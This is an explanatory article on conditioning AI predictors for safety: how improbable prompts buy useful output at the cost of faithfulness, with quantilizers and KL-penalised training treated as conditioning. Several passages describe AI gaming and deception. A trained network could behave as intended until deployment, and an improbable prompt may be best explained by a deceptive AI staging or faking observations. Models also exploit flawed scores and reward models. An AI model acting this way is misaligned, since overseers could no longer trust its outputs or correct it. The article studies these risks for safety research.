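# The usefulness-plausibility tradeoff in conditioning AI predictors for safety

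## How choosing what a predictor assumes became a safety proposal

The usefulness-plausibility tradeoff is a difficulty with one proposal for using powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safely. Developers would build a *predictor*, an AI system trained only to predict which observations or text are likely, not to bring about any outcome. Users would get valuable work from it by choosing what it assumes before it predicts. For example, someone who wants a better battery might supply the first page of a report by a team that spent ten years on batteries, and let the predictor write the rest. What the user supplies is called the *condition*. The tradeoff is between how valuable a condition makes the output and how likely the condition is to come true. The researchers who developed the proposal in 2022 and 2023 were mostly concerned with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what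 their developers intend, and had large language models in mind.

### A prompt as a condition

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of building one, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the passage as a whole:

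P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". *Training goals for large language models* (Treutlein, 2022) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts, in which conditioning works as it does in ordinary Bayesian statistics. The model's *training distribution* is the range of text it learned from and how often each kind occurs. The product above is the model's estimate of that distribution.

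A prompt fixes the first few tokens. The model's output then answers a narrow question: among texts that might turn up in the training data and that begin like this, how do they usually go on? Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, gives the example of a prompt that announces an asteroid impact and ends by introducing the last public broadcast before the strike. A weak model would produce something that sounds like a broadcast. A very strong one would have to allow for how society changes once people know what is coming, and even for how long before the impact the transmitters fail. (Prompting is the simplest way to impose a condition. Further training on selected examples can sometimes do the same job.)

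To continue such a text well, a predictor needs some account of what was going on in the world when somebody wrote it. Nobody tells it that. It has to work backwards from the words, and the rule for doing so is again Bayesian:

P(continuation | text) = sum over s of P(s | text) × P(continuation | s, text)

P(s | text) is proportional to P(s) × P(text | s)

Here s stands for a state the world might have been in. A state's weight depends on how likely the state was before anyone saw the text and how likely the text was given that state. The prediction is an average over all the states, and those with the most weight dominate it.

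*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest statement of the proposal, illustrates the backward step with an example in which the condition is that someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow. The treasure is unlikely to have been buried overnight, so the predictor gives nearly all the probability to states in which it was already underground yesterday. A condition about the future therefore changes what the predictor assumes about the past, even though causes only run forward in time.

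What the predictor infers also depends on what it has already learned. Another of their examples concerns Hubinger himself. Given only that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor with little information about him might favour the explanation that he went home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a predictor with that information might favour an earthquake instead. This matters a good deal for the safety of the method, because the predictor's probabilities determine which explanation it infers for the condition the user writes.

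Whether real language models do this is debatable. Hubinger and colleagues think large ones must, at least roughly, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and a model that represented only the author would predict badly. They expect models to represent distant matters coarsely and whatever bears directly on the text in more detail. A commenter on one of the early posts doubted this, pointing to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. That is a fair objection to the picture of a model playing out history step by step. It is a weaker objection to the formula, because a predictor that takes shortcuts still has to weigh rival explanations of a text somehow to continue it well.

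### Observations and facts

A predictor is connected to the world only through its training data. People do things, some of them write about it online, a developer's software collects part of what they wrote, filters remove some of that, and another program splits the rest into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the model's "camera". A user can neither ask for nor directly assume anything that cannot reach the training data through the camera.

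The word "predictor" comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to a human judge. Some sequences are far too complicated for the judge to follow. One might keep thieves out, while another might produce the same predicted video by letting a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera.

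To predict the video correctly in the case of the theft, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere internally, but its output does not reveal the screen. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", and they explain why the obvious remedy may fail. Developers could train an extra component to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But a component that had learned to report what happened would give the same answers in all of those cases as one that had learned to report what a human viewer would conclude from the video, so the training scores could not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues favour using more cameras, which make tampering harder, but they do not want safety to depend on an arms race between sensors and plans.

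The same gap limits what a user can have a predictor assume. A user can supply video that shows a diamond, but making the predictor assume the diamond is there would require finding where the predictor represents that fact, which is the unsolved problem. Hubinger and colleagues call the conditions available to a user *observation conditionals* because they specify only what someone saw or wrote, and the predictor has to infer the state of the world from that. A user who wants the predictor to assume that governments banned AI research can supply news reports of the ban, but the predictor could infer that a novelist or a hoaxer wrote them.

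If a prompt bears the date 2030, Treutlein notes, the model cannot tell whether the text comes from 2030 or from a present-day author pretending to live then. A commenter on the same post argued that the training distribution already contains many people pretending to write from the future, so a request for an alignment textbook from a hundred years ahead will most likely produce another imitation. Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text would probably not be enough, and suggested training a model to take observations as a separate input. Developers could, for instance, attach a date and web address to every training document and set these fields when they use the model. That would help, but a label is still only an observation, and people can forge labels or get them wrong.

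### Predicting people, never AI systems

Christiano and colleagues had in mind a predictor that an AI system uses to choose its actions, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that this use would probably require eliciting latent knowledge first. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a predictor could do anything both safe and competitive without it. They propose having it predict people doing difficult work, in the present or the future, in a world without powerful AI. A user might supply an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the results a year later. To predict the results, the predictor has to work out what the researcher would have done in the meantime, so the user gets a year of research without waiting for it. Their recurring example is alignment research, which they chose because it seems to contain the hard parts of any demanding task. They think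 the same problems and techniques would carry over to other tasks.

The proposal has the model predict only human authors because an accurate prediction is harmless if the predicted author is harmless, but may be dangerous if the author is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person who tries their best to work out what a malign superintelligence would say, and then says it. Nobody should take that person's advice, even though the person is no smarter than other people. On this view, developers should avoid the usual practice of having a language model continue a text in the voice of an AI assistant.

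Part of the appeal of a predictor is that it ranks outcomes by how likely they are and has no preference among them. Jose illustrates this with paperclips, the standard example of a trivial goal that a powerful AI might pursue to everyone's ruin. If a predictor is conditioned on someone obtaining a great many paperclips, its output describes a person buying them in a shop.

Another argument for predictors concerns training. Developers cannot write a goal into a neural network. They can only select for networks that score well, and a network with a different goal could score well by behaving as they want until it is deployed. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this danger grows with the complexity of the intended goal, because a simpler goal is more likely to take the place of a complicated one. Satisfying human preferences is complicated even for a system that knows everything about the world,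 because the goal must still specify which facts count as preferences and how to combine them. Predicting the next token is a simple goal, because almost all the difficulty lies in knowing the world, which every capable system must do anyway. They conclude that predictors pose the easiest version of this problem that they know of.

The argument has two weaknesses, which its proponents acknowledge. First, a predictor also needs a rule for which stream of data it is predicting. A safe rule, tied to one physical process that collects data, may be harder to learn than a loose rule that covers any stream resembling the data so far. Second, the argument applies most clearly to models that have only been pre-trained. Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it based on people's ratings of its answers. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure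 whether the result is still a predictor under a particular condition or something else.

### Two titles and GPT-3.5

The 2023 paper includes a small demonstration, now mainly of historical interest. Hubinger and colleagues took a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, set it to always choose the most probable token, and gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The output began with the statement that unfortunately no single solution exists, followed by general remarks about defining a system's goals and including ethical considerations. This was a sound prediction, because anyone who came across a paper with that title at the time would have been right to expect little more.

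They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, which attributed the document to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that published the diamond thought experiment. This time the model appeared to attempt the problem instead of evading it, and produced an introduction that promised a full solution, with a set of principles and strategies to follow.

Nobody could tell whether the output was the model's best attempt, because the condition called only for a document that claims to solve alignment, and far more documents claim to solve a famous problem than actually solve one. The evidence also comes from only two prompts, though Hubinger and colleagues report that they printed the first sample each time and did not pick among several. The new title did not seem to work on the original model without the further training. They had also removed an earlier example, which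 used a future date instead of the ARC label, after closer checks made them doubt that the effect was real. The pair of titles is best read as an illustration of how an observation conditional works and how little it guarantees.

### From forum posts to the paper

The idea developed in posts on online forums for alignment research. Jose credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who described language models as simulators, and Treutlein credits the main idea behind his own version to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The series that led to the paper began when Hubinger asked in a short post whether, given a trustworthy model of the world and a prompt describing a helpful researcher called Alice, other conditions could expose an Alice who was only pretending. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) proposed traps for a deceptive Alice, and then a plan called "Patient Research"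 that did not involve her. In the world it describes, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000 researchers finish a textbook with proofs, others spend a century checking it, and the prompt ends where the textbook's contents begin. Treutlein and Jose, both mentored by Hubinger, published their posts in July 2022. In January 2023 Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton combined the work in the paper, which they also released as a sequence of posts, one for each section.

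Jermyn granted that his two-thousand-year ban described an improbable world. One of the first commenters worried about this, and suggested that the most likely world to fit such a story might be one where a deceptive AI had already taken over and was staging it. In September 2022 Lucassen and Hubinger made this worry the central problem of the approach in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. To get work much better than people would produce anyway, a user has to give the predictor a condition that is unlikely to come true. The less likely the condition, the less sure the user can be that the predictor is predicting the world the user meant.

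## Why valuable outputs seem to need improbable conditions

The *usefulness* of a condition is how much better the output is than what the predictor would give, or people would produce, without it. If V is the value of an output to the user and c is the condition, then

usefulness of c = E[V | c] − E[V]

where E stands for the average over the outputs the predictor might give. The argument that Lucassen and Hubinger made central has three steps:

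1. Without a special condition, the predictor produces roughly what people would have produced anyway.
2. To get something better, the user has to select for it.
3. Selecting for it means assuming something less likely.

The first step has exceptions that matter in practice. Nobody can judge how bad the tradeoff is without a way to measure "less likely" in the last step.

### Useful work from likely conditions

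Soon after describing the two-thousand-year research programme, Jermyn looked for requests that stay close to how the world will probably go. The simplest, which he called "Generate", asks for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, five years in the future. It needs no special condition, because people will probably still be posting on the forum then. The user gets only what people would have written anyway, but gets it five years early.

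"Direct" adds the mild assumption that researchers spend more of their time on the parts of the problem the user thinks most important. "Ask" seeks hindsight by having the predictor write a 2027 forum post by Paul Christiano titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". Researchers do write such posts, so the condition is fairly plausible, and the answer could save years of work in the wrong direction. Jermyn would use all three together and decide where to direct the next request based on the answers from "Ask". He kept the span to five years because the chance that an AI system wrote the posts rises with time, and he was willing to shorten it.

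A user can also draw many ordinary samples. A thousand continuations of one likely prompt may contain nothing that a competent person couldn't produce, but most organisations can't buy a thousand competent attempts in an afternoon. If the problem splits into a thousand separate parts, the user can keep every output instead of selecting among them.

This works for broad problems but much less well for deep ones, where each step depends on the one before and so can't be done in parallel. The user also can't simply feed five years of posts back in as if they had all appeared that morning and ask for the next five years, because it is wildly improbable that five years of research would appear overnight.

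The default output is no better than what people would write, but a predictor can produce more of it, sooner. The argument for a tradeoff applies to users who need higher quality or greater depth.

### Counting improbability in bits

The probability that matters here is the condition's *natural probability*, written x: how likely the condition is to come true, by the predictor's lights, with no AI manipulating events. Its improbability in bits is

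bits = −log₂ x

One bit is the improbability of a coin landing heads, and 20 bits is the improbability of twenty heads in a row, about one in a million. Bits are convenient because they add when requirements are independent.

A short calculation shows why large gains need small probabilities. Suppose the value of an output is never negative. The average value without the condition includes the cases where the condition holds, so it is at least x × E[V | c]. Therefore

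E[V | c] ≤ E[V] / x

A condition that makes the average output ten times as valuable can have a probability of at most one in ten. But an improbable condition doesn't necessarily make the output more valuable. For example, a researcher is very unlikely to own eleven parrots, but assuming that they do doesn't improve the output.

How much a well-chosen condition gains depends on how quality varies. Suppose a user ranks the predictor's outputs by quality and keeps only the best fraction q. A random output falls in that group with probability q, so the selection costs log₂(1/q) bits. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average of the group lies φ(z)/q standard deviations above the overall average, where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. The last column of the table assumes instead a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few outputs are worth vastly more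 than the rest. (It is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.)

| Kept | 1/q | Bits | Gain if quality is normal | Average value if heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 2 | 1 | 0.8 standard deviations | 1.4 times the overall average |
| Best 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 2.7 standard deviations | 10 times |
| Best millionth | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.95 standard deviations | 1,000 times |

In the normal case, going from the best 1% to the best millionth makes selection ten thousand times stricter but adds only 2.3 standard deviations, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. Strict selection gains much more in the heavy-tailed case. Research may be closer to the heavy-tailed case, since a few results matter more than thousands of others, so the normal example probably understates what a user could gain.

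Suppose a user wants a month of work in which each of thirty days is as good as the best 10% of an average researcher's days. Each such day has a probability of one in ten, or 3.3 bits of improbability. If the days were independent, the whole month would have a probability of one in 10³⁰, or 100 bits. But days are not independent. If one researcher in 10,000 works at that level all the time, the condition has at most about 13 bits of improbability, and the predictor will infer that researcher rather than an ordinary one with a very long run of luck. A condition is therefore at least as probable as the most probable explanation the predictor can find for it.

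In Jermyn's two-thousand-year programme, the gain comes from time, which adds little improbability by itself because the year 4000 will arrive anyway. But it is improbable that nobody builds powerful AI before then. His prompt secures this with a ban, controls on chips and institutions that last for twenty centuries, and each added condition makes the whole scenario less probable. With invented but generous figures of one in 1,000 for the ban, one in a million for its lasting and one in 50 for the spending on alignment, the improbability already exceeds 35 bits. The real figure would be higher, because the ban begins in 2000 and a predictor's training data show that no such thing happened. *Conditioning Generative Models* attributes the improbability to detail, since solving alignment need not be unlikely but nobody knows how to describe a likely world in any detail. A user can reduce the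 improbability by leaving details out and letting the predictor fill in whatever is most probable.

### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

In AI safety, the idea of keeping the best fraction predates large language models. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a milder alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that trades on the stock market to make money and causes a crash because its score doesn't penalise crashes. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. It imitates people when q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

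The attraction is a guarantee about harms that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cut-off gets D(a)/q, and one below it gets zero. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a)/q. So for every action

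Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the hidden harm of the action, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

Suppose one human plan in a billion is catastrophic. If a quantilizer keeps the best 1% of plans, its chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most one in ten million. If it keeps only the best millionth, the bound rises to one in a thousand. A catastrophic plan has about 30 bits of improbability under the base distribution, and keeping the best fraction q removes up to log₂(1/q) of them. The chance reaches these bounds when every catastrophic plan also scores extremely well, which is the case people worry about.

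Taylor also proved that no other method does better on these terms. If a method gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee fails. Within that limit, a quantilizer scores highest, because it gives the best-scoring actions the full boost until the probabilities add up to 1. By contrast, a system that maximises a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour tends to choose a single action. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that that action's hidden harm could be unlimited.

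The guarantee may not hold if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Human behaviour may then be acceptable on average only because rare large benefits offset rare large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that when harms and benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. The arithmetic is the same as for the researcher's good month. A system that picks from the best 10% every day for thirty days can make a harmful sequence up to 10³⁰ times as likely as it was among people.

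Carey also tried the method on three simulated control tasks and games, giving each system a flawed score and a set of human demonstrations. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to move forward without falling. Systems trained purely to maximise the score exploited the flaw every time, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a strict quantilizer (q = 0.01) did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The only task that met the assumptions of Taylor's guarantee was a pinball game, where quantilizing did not help. These small experiments are better evidence that maximising is dangerous than that quantilizing is valuable.

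### Selecting from a language model

Jermyn connected the two ideas in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). A language model trained on human writing can supply the base distribution. The user prompts it for a good person's plan for some task, draws about 1/q samples and keeps the best. Commenters on the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* consider this method nearly as good as an exact quantilizer. It has much the same guarantee, because the chance that a given plan appears among N samples is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single sample.

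Jermyn concluded that quantilizing makes a model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. One sample is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. With many samples, the user may get a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or one of today's most capable biologists having the best insight of their life, but may also get a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute, since a million samples give only about 20 bits of selection, and he thought larger models with longer training would probably be a better use of it.

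Carey made the related point that a language model continuing a prompt already behaves like a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. This q is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. At three bits a word, a hundred-word prompt has a probability of one in 2³⁰⁰, so the guarantee only limits harm to 2³⁰⁰ times the base harm, which rules out nothing.

This is correct for the bound, but it would make a request for a soup recipe look as dangerous as one for a finished theory of alignment. Most of a prompt's bits specify its exact wording and subject. Chess manuals are a tiny share of all text, but some certainly exist, so asking for one assumes nothing unusual about the world. Natural probability leaves out these harmless bits and measures only how likely the world is to contain what the condition describes. A finished theory of alignment is difficult to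 request because the world is unlikely to contain one.

A commenter on Jermyn's post thought the statistical downside of filtering, which worried Jermyn, was fairly unimportant, and that the larger danger was an unsafe training distribution. Quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all when the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter took the expense of filtering more seriously, but suggested that developers could train a second model on the filtered outputs so that they would need to filter only once.

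The bound supports part of this reply. It equals the base harm multiplied by 1/q, so both numbers matter. If one output in a hundred is dangerous, the best 1% could consist entirely of dangerous outputs. If only one in a trillion is dangerous, even the best millionth is tolerably safe. But when a user needs selection that strict, the bound is a million times the base harm, so it stays low only if the base distribution is extremely safe.

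### Training as a way of imposing a condition

Developers rarely select outputs by drawing a million samples. They more often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the usual form of this training is also a way of conditioning the model on an assumption.

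They start with what happens when developers maximise the score alone. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text and repeats it for ever. This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's texts, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. With π₀ for the old model, π for the new one, r(x) for the score of text x and β for the strength of the penalty, training aims to maximise

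E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

The model that does this best is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is one line of algebra. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the score as the evidence. The evidence can be an event, such as a rater accepting the text. If the rater accepts each text x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score, then the accepted texts from the old model follow exactly the distribution π*.

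For example, suppose 90% of a model's texts are poor and score 0, and 10% are good and score 1. With β = 1, the rater accepts 43% of texts, and 23% of those are good. With β = 0.25, it accepts only 12%, and 86% of those are good. A weaker penalty therefore corresponds to a less probable condition (3.1 bits instead of 1.2). The bound on harm also carries over, with the rater's acceptance rate replacing q.

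This is why Hubinger and colleagues count such training, alongside prompting, as a way to impose a condition. The equivalence holds for the ideal model π*, which actual training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues note that the score usually comes from another model trained on people's ratings, whose errors the model in training can learn to exploit. They also mention that in earlier experiments the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their account did not explain. In the ideal case, normally distributed scores would produce exactly this pattern. The table above shows the same slow growth for normally distributed quality.

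The equivalence also means that developers can reach the same target without training. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) presents QALIGN, which leaves the model unchanged and draws samples that approach the distribution π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to agents whose internals the user cannot access, and conditions a whole sequence of steps.

### A theorem about probability and quality

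Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, turned the formula for π* into a theorem. Taking logarithms gives, for any text x,

log π*(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

Suppose someone draws a large collection of N texts from the trained model. By a standard result of information theory, the average of log π*(x) over the collection will almost certainly be close to a fixed number, the negative of the model's entropy. The chance of missing it by more than a given margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. For transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, it shrinks exponentially. Since log Z is also fixed,

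average of log π₀(x) + (average of r(x)) / β ≈ a constant

If one collection of texts scores higher on average than another, its texts must be less probable under the original model, by about 1.44 bits per text for each β of difference in average score.

Tan and colleagues tested this on models built from Meta's Llama 2 language models. They drew answers to 1,000 prompts under 25 different sampling settings and resampled them into 50,000 large collections. They varied the settings because, under a single setting, average probability and average score barely differ between large collections. Across collections, the two averages had a correlation of −0.93, but across individual answers the correlation between probability and score was 0.38, so more probable answers tended to be slightly better. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

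The positive figure is a reason not to read the third step of the argument too literally. A better text is not always less likely, since fluent, sensible answers are often both good and probable. The tradeoff appears when someone shifts a trained model's outputs as a whole towards higher scores.

The theorem is also narrower than the original worry. It uses the probability of an output's exact wording under the old model, while the worry is about the natural probability of a state of the world. It also defines quality as a helpfulness score rather than progress on a hard problem. The theorem confirms the logic of selection, but it doesn't show how improbable a world the user must assume to get a given piece of research.

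Later work has measured another drawback of the same kind of training, a loss of diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares two versions of Llama 3 on real user requests. The version trained on human preferences scored almost six times as high on quality but was only about a third as diverse as the original. This matters because the easiest way to get useful work from likely conditions is to draw many ordinary samples, and a thousand samples are much less useful when most of them contain the same idea.

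## What it means for a prediction to stay in the intended world

When a user supplies the first page of a report by a careful human team, they have a situation in mind. This is the *intended world*, written W below, though it is really a large set of possible worlds, because the user doesn't care what the team members were called or what the weather was like. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the prediction comes from the intended world and not from another explanation of the text. For a predictor that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the faithfulness of a condition c is

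P(W | c) = P(W and c) / [P(W and c) + P(c without W)]

Making the intended world less likely shrinks P(W and c), which lowers faithfulness unless P(c without W) shrinks by at least the same factor. Suppose the chance that the intended world exists and produces the text is one in a billion, and the chance that anything else produces it is one in a trillion. Faithfulness is then 99.9%. If the two chances are 1% and 2%, faithfulness is only a third, even though the text is thirty million times more likely.

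At a faithfulness of 99.9%, one output in a thousand comes entirely from some other world, with nothing in it to mark the difference, rather than every output being slightly contaminated. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains why, for systems trained to imitate people. Drawing a text from an average over many states of the world is equivalent to picking one state at random and then writing as if that state were known. The post is mainly about missing knowledge. A person who remembers a fact doesn't need to look it up, so an imitator that lacks the fact doesn't look it up either, but guesses and continues as confidently as the person would have.

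### Improbable or merely unfamiliar

People call a condition "unlikely" when the predictor gives it a low probability, when they give it a low probability themselves, or when it looks nothing like the training data. A condition can have one of these properties without the others, and each causes different problems.

A particular irregular run of 100 coin flips has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, or 100 bits of improbability, far more than the 35 bits estimated earlier for part of Jermyn's two-thousand-year research programme. But lists of coin flips are familiar, so a predictor will continue one without trouble. Next year's newspapers, by contrast, will almost certainly report on governments, products and scandals that no training text mentions, so a page from one of them is likely but unfamiliar. Such a page doesn't call for a strange explanation, but a predictor may still continue it badly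 because the subjects are unfamiliar.

The predictor may also assign a condition a different probability than the user does. Hubinger and colleagues consider a condition in which a nuclear war sets civilisation back but some safety researchers survive and keep working. They include it because such a war would delay powerful AI and is, in their view, not that unlikely. But a predictor might have a better theory of international politics than any human, and might rate a major nuclear war as extremely unlikely. The condition would then be far less probable than the user thought, and the predictor might favour a sinister explanation for the news reports of the war.

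Only the predictor's beliefs enter the formula for faithfulness. The user's beliefs still matter because the user chooses the condition, and a user with a wrong estimate may choose one that is too implausible without noticing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest first asking the predictor for its probabilities. They expect this to work for future events but to be much harder for alternative versions of the present, which contradict what the predictor has already learned.

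A predictor may also assign an outcome a higher probability than the user does. For example, a predictor that has picked up scattered hints of a nearly finished proof may rate its publication as quite likely when the user thinks it extremely unlikely. Underestimating the probability makes the predictor somewhat less useful, because the user will ask for less than they safely could.

### How a prediction leaves the intended world

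A prompt meant to describe the intended world can often also be read as fiction or parody, because people write a lot of stories and jokes about things that have not happened. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would also make a great April Fools' post. They propose giving the predictor more observations, such as the book still being online on several later dates, technical reviews, news coverage, and endorsements that researchers have signed cryptographically.

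Whether an extra observation helps depends on how much better it fits the intended world than the rival:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | intended world) / P(observation | rival)

If a joke is twice as likely as a real textbook, but signed endorsements are a hundred times more likely for a real textbook than for a joke, adding the endorsements to the condition makes the odds 50 to 1 in favour of the real textbook. The longer condition is less probable than the original but more faithful to the intended world. Adding evidence works only against alternatives that are unlikely to produce it, so it would fail against a hidden AI that could fake any observation.

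A second rival explanation for the text is the true one, that a user typed it to get a prediction. Training data now contains many examples of people prompting language models, so a predictor might recognise a prompt and continue it with what the user would have written next. Users could try to make their conditions indistinguishable from real observations, for example by training another model to detect fakes and discarding the conditions it flags. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. A genuine page from the future might contain the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but a user today couldn't supply them. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that identifies the text as a prompt and still predicts what would follow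 if the text were real, but they are unsure whether training would produce one.

The predictor may also conclude that it wrote the text itself, because a language model produces long texts by adding a token and then reading the result back as input. If it did, the correct prediction is whatever it writes next, so any continuation is accurate. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem and the previous one anyway, because a model with either problem would be useless for ordinary work too.

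Small inconsistencies can have the same effect. If a user supplies a fake video in which objects fall slightly unrealistically, the predictor may take it for a scene from an animated film. A simulated person can also cause the problem. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a predictor simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that the questions are oddly specific, conclude that he is in a simulation, and stop behaving like the real Gates.

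Other failures come from the predictor's training data about what really happened. Jermyn worries about a condition that should prevent the Industrial Revolution. A predictor trained on millions of documents that mention aeroplanes may still predict them a few centuries later, in a history with no industry to build them. That prediction fits neither the intended world nor any other coherent one. He responded by ruling out alternative pasts and making assumptions only about the time after the training data ends. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same problem with a nuclear war in 2020. Data up to 2022 shows that there was no such war, so a predictor trained on it might treat reports of the war as fiction or as evidence that someone had tampered with the record. Training only on data from before 2020 would avoid the contradiction but discard a lot of data. Even then, the predictor would have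 one fact about later history, that somebody built it, and might distort every scenario so that this still happens.

The predictor may also generalise badly. Training only constrains its behaviour on inputs like those it learned from, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that its behaviour elsewhere could in principle be anything. Suppose a condition describes a researcher far more capable than any who has ever published. The predictor might produce a sound extrapolation of good research, or an exaggerated version of its style, with longer proofs and grander claims. Its mistakes need not resemble those of a brilliant person. The formula for faithfulness does not cover this case, because the predictor no longer follows it.

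Finally, the predictor may be right that something else explains the text better. This depends on what other explanations are available, as well as on how improbable the text is under the intended one. Suppose one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair. A fair coin gives an irregular run of 100 flips the same probability as 100 heads, one in 2¹⁰⁰. A two-headed coin can't produce the irregular run, so the fair coin remains the best explanation for it. But a two-headed coin always produces 100 heads, so after that run the odds are more than 10²⁴ to one that the coin has two heads. A user who wanted to know how a fair coin behaves after a lucky streak will get a prediction about a trick coin.

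Rival explanations also change over time. Hubinger and colleagues note that in 1990 the best explanation of an exceptionally strong game of chess was two exceptional human players, while by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer program. Some rivals are harmless. If a predictor is asked to assume unusually good alignment research today, it might infer that the field started earlier or attracted more people, which many users would accept as part of the intended world. The predictor might also infer that all its data comes from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next. Extra observations can't exclude this, because a simulation could contain them too. Hubinger and colleagues think the protection would have to come from the safe rule mentioned earlier, which ties the predictor to one physical process that collects data.

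Better predictors should make fewer errors caused by memory and poor generalisation, but they will still infer other explanations, because those inferences are often correct. A perfect predictor would be better than a mediocre one at distinguishing forged observations from real ones, and at recognising that a manipulator would explain the text better than a lucky team of researchers would. The next section calculates when a manipulator is the better explanation.

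### Observing, intervening and supposing

Part of the difficulty is that conditioning differs slightly from the operation users have in mind. Someone who sees that a barometer has fallen should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives no reason to expect one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(a) for actions like pushing the needle, which set a quantity from outside and cut it off from its usual causes. P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

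Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how sequence models confuse the two. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert that show which box they opened and what was inside, but not what they knew. It correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize:

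P(prize | opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, infers that the prize must be in box 1, and becomes certain of success. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which reveals nothing about the boxes:

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = ½

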